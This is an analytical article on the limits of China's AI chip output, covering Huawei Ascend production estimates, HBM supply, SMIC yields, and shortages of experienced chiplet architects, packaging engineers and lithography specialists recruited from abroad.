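The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of about 880,000 H100s, the AI chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Nvidia's own 2026 output to equal 23 million H100s, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

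Epoch built up its estimate from the memory available for each type of chip:

| Ascend chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch expects the foreign stockpile to run out this year. Even the estimate of 240,000 may be too high, because no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026).

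Huawei's supply of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, looks less tight. Each Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres, so the 1.07 million units in the table need 2.14 million working dies. A standard wafer fits roughly 140 dies, so even if 70% were defective, about 51,000 wafers would be enough. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, so by this rough calculation, making the dies would take less than a month of that capacity.

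SMIC also has many other customers. It was running at 98% of capacity in November, and the AI developer DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year for the latest chips, according to an analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Smaller chip designers may therefore find it harder than Huawei to get dies made. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* lists manufacturing capacity at foundries like SMIC and the share of chips that work as the first limits on Cambricon's plans, and HBM as the next.

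China's planning agency said in August that the main Chinese contract chipmakers had all used more than 90% of their capacity in the first half of 2026, Yicai reported. This is evidence against a general lack of factory staff, because machines stand idle when nobody is available to run or repair them. But a fully staffed fab can still produce many defective chips.

### Experience and the share of working chips

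Experience affects output most directly through yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps. If each of 500 steps ruins 0.1% of the remaining chips, 61% work at the end, but if each step ruins 0.2%, only 37% do.

To raise the yield, engineers have to work out which step is causing a defect that may not show up until much later. Much of the knowledge they need is tacit, meaning that people learn it on the job and find it hard to write down. A graduate may understand the physics of etching but has not yet seen how the machines in a particular fab behave after a thousand wafers. Adding more graduates doesn't speed up the learning much, since they all have to train on the same few production lines.

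Yields can differ widely even between companies that can buy the same machines. When Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, Samsung's initial yield was reportedly 10–20% and TSMC's 60–80% (Grunewald and Phenicie, *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, 2023). Samsung had switched to a new type of transistor, which probably explains part of the difference.

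SMIC's task is harder because it can't buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Instead, it exposes the same layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which slows production and creates more chances for defects. Huawei seems to have adapted its chip design to this problem. The two dies in its 910C measured about 665 square millimetres each, and Epoch thinks Huawei cut them to 400 in the Ascend 950 because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The change reduced computing power per chip somewhat, but it made Huawei less dependent on SMIC's engineers reaching a high yield.

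### Chiplet architects and packaging engineers

The scarcest specialists in processor design are architects who work with chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package. They decide how to divide the processor, how the pieces exchange data and how to connect the memory. The AI chip company Enflame advertised one such job at up to 1.8 million yuan a year. An insider at a listed AI chipmaker told Yicai Global that probably only 200 to 300 people in China meet the job's requirements. Most of them already work for leading companies.

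The estimate is one person's guess, and it depends on Enflame's requirement of more than ten years' experience in chip architecture. Most Chinese chiplet projects are still at an early stage, so few people could have worked on them for that long. More people would qualify if employers accepted five years.

Long experience is valuable, though, because some design mistakes come to light only when the finished chip runs real work. Grunewald and Phenicie report that designing an advanced AI chip takes a year or longer, and that Google left 15 to 27 months between generations of its own AI chips. At that pace, an architect sees four to eight generations in ten years, and one who has seen fewer has had fewer chances to learn from such mistakes. Universities can admit more students, but graduates still need years of work to gain this experience.

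New job advertisements for chiplet specialists rose by 211.2% in a year and by 451.4% over two years. Yicai Global does not give the starting number, so the increase may be from a small base. The pay is better evidence of scarcity. These jobs offered an average of 649,500 yuan a year, more than twice the chip industry average.

Architects affect how good each chip is more than how many China makes. Their work matters especially in China because its fabs can't shrink transistors much further. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the performance of the Ascend 950. Epoch expects SMIC's next process to fit only 20% more transistors into the same area, which leaves a factor of about 3.3 to come mainly from larger dies and more dies per package.

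That makes advanced packaging more important, which joins dies and memory so closely that they function as one chip. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. If each of these ten parts has a 99% chance of being attached correctly, about 90% of the finished packages work, but at 97% only about 74% do. Every failure wastes good dies and HBM, so better packaging engineers could get more finished chips out of the same scarce memory.

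China is strong in ordinary packaging. Grunewald and Phenicie report that it had 22% of the world's packaging plants, but that Taiwanese companies dominated advanced packaging. Workers who attach single chips to frames get little practice in aligning the thousands of tiny connections between chips that advanced packaging requires. Advertisements for advanced packaging jobs rose by 134.6% in the past year, with average pay of 422,400 yuan.

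### Why a few hundred people can matter more than 200,000

Suppose that every AI chip project needs three senior architects and 200 other engineers. With enough other engineers, an industry with 240 such architects can run 80 projects at once. An 81st project would require three more architects, even if the industry added 10,000 junior engineers. The headline gap of 200,000 covers every kind of chip worker, so China could close most of it without gaining any senior architects.

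AI chip companies are also small. Stan (2026) reports in *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* that Cambricon has granted shares to 944 employees, or 85.3% of its workforce, which implies a total of about 1,100 people. The company aims to produce 500,000 AI chips this year. Losing a dozen key engineers could badly set back a company of that size.

Cambricon clearly wants to prevent this. It has released shares to 124 core staff, with an average value of 5.57 million yuan per person, about 19 times the average salary in this year's chip job advertisements. AMEC, which makes etching machines and other equipment for fabs, has a share plan for more than 97% of its employees. Such a broad plan is weak evidence of a shortage of specialists because it includes many ordinary staff, so Cambricon's awards are the stronger evidence. A rising share price can also make an award look more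 generous than the company intended.

Stan adds that Chinese chip firms are poaching from one another, which can hurt the project an architect leaves but doesn't reduce the country's total experience. China also needs only a few successful AI chip designs, so if most of the 200 to 300 architects already work for the leading firms, the shortage may hurt newcomers far more than it reduces national output.

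### HBM

To make HBM, a company stacks memory dies and connects them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. It has to make good dies first, then thin, align and bond them without damaging the stack. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung have years of practice at this. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, and its smaller rival XMC are only starting to increase production.

CXMT does not seem to be short of workers. Its staff doubled in two years, yet it still had little HBM to sell at the start of 2026. The workforce is young, so few employees can have spent long making any kind of memory. It is hard to tell how much this inexperience slows the company down, because CXMT is also short of production capacity. SemiAnalysis, as cited by Epoch, expects CXMT to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

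If China gets more memory, it will also need people who can connect it to processors. The insider who spoke to Yicai Global expects HBM interface design to be one of the three worst skill shortages of the next three to five years, along with links between chips and the design of whole systems for AI work.

### Equipment and engineers from abroad

Experience may matter most in building the machines that make chips. Until 2025 only the Dutch company ASML had built a working EUV machine, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Chinese engineers therefore could not learn by running the machines at home, so the country turned to people who had worked abroad.

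According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025. Reuters' sources said that copying the technology would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. China had offered chip experts abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan and help with buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff were prime targets for recruitment because they knew the technology and were less restricted by professional ties.

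The project also employs around 100 recent graduates, who take apart and reassemble components of lithography machines while a camera films each desk. Graduates can do useful work of this kind, but these graduates had machines to copy and experienced people to direct the project.

The account rests largely on anonymous sources, and China has published no test results. Some details are in public records. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

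The prototype could generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by December 2025. Reuters' sources said its weaknesses were mainly because precise optics, like those made by ASML's German supplier Zeiss, were hard to obtain. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to commercial chips.

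China is closer to producing its own DUV machines. In July 2026, Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reported that the state-owned company Aishengna had begun mass production after absorbing teams from two Chinese lithography firms. It planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Combining the teams suggests that Chinese lithography experts were too few, or too scattered, for either firm to succeed alone. Potkin's source said the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

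Fabs have also recruited abroad. The South China Morning Post's *China’s top school Tsinghua creates chip college to address severe talent shortage* reports that China has tried to attract Taiwanese managers with experience of running chip plants. In 2020, SMIC more than quadrupled the salary of one of them, its co-chief executive Liang Mong-song. Simon told the US commission in 2023 that China had also hired retired or part-time engineers from South Korea and Japan, much as South Korea once did to catch up with Japan.

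This source of experience has become harder to draw on. Taiwan has threatened to prosecute anyone who helps transfer chip expertise to the mainland, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war*. Simon said that fewer Taiwanese engineers were working at mainland firms and that several former Samsung employees faced charges over the company's intellectual property.

Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a US licence to support the production of advanced chips in China. Simon said that Americans working for Chinese chip firms had had to leave, but he did not say how many, and the rule doesn't cover older types of chips. SMIC still reached volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2023, though the rule may have slowed the company down.

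Simon concluded that the burden of solving the shortage fell "squarely on the domestic education system". The EUV project is a counterexample, because its most important people had gained their expertise at ASML. But such recruits are few. In 2021, *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimated that about 1,100 Chinese nationals worked for equipment makers outside China. CSET found that few of them returned, but that those who did brought valuable know-how and often got top jobs.

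### Talent compared with equipment and memory

Simon said talent could be either the "Achilles heel" of China's chip industry or its main source of competitive advantage. He expected the shortage to be among the most serious obstacles of the next few years. Grunewald and Phenicie treat talent and know-how as one of five inputs, alongside design software, equipment and materials, written knowledge, and money, without ranking them.

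More recent analyses of AI chips usually put physical inputs first. Epoch regards HBM as the main bottleneck, with the weaker performance of Huawei's chips becoming more important by 2028. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* lists advanced chip manufacturing, HBM and advanced packaging as the technologies to which China has severely limited access. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* argues that restrictions on equipment have set back Chinese AI chip production significantly. (IAPS, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also published Grunewald and Phenicie's report.)

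Chinese executives at a trade forum in Shanghai in March 2026 named the workforce as a bottleneck, along with equipment and electronic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip industry leaders say AI demand is straining equipment*. David Wang, who stressed equipment most, runs the equipment maker ACM Research and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

American Affairs (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that Chinese equipment is now in the ascendant. That claim fits some types of machine better than others. A July 2025 CSET analysis found that Chinese firms gained eight percentage points of market share in both polishing and dry etching tools between 2019 and 2024, while lithography remained a critical constraint.

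CSET's *The Chipmakers* examines the American chip workforce, and another CSET study estimates that new American fabs may need 3,500 highly skilled workers born abroad. These findings are about the United States, not China. Web searches found no CSET translation of a Chinese document on chip talent, although CSET's translation library may contain one.

Simon and the later analysts disagree less than they seem to, because export controls are one cause of the shortage of experience. The controls prevent employers from buying certain machines, so their engineers can't practice on them. The controls also make experience more valuable, since SMIC needs unusually good engineers to make advanced chips with older equipment.

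None of these sources isolates the effect of labour on AI chip output. Epoch's model of HBM, for instance, includes the number of wafers, the yield and the computing power that each chip pairs with its memory, but not staffing. Skilled engineers or better machines could improve all three. To separate their effects, researchers would need to compare fabs with similar equipment but different levels of experience, and Chinese chipmakers don't publish such data.

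Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much difference better engineers could make in the short run. If they had doubled the amount of usable HBM from every Chinese wafer in 2026, Huawei could have made another 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, each with about half the computing power of an H100. Its output would have risen from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 4.3%.

The effect could be much larger over several years. If inexperience delayed CXMT's expansion by one year, its HBM capacity at the end of 2028 would be 45% less than planned, at the 55,000 wafers a month now forecast for the end of 2027.
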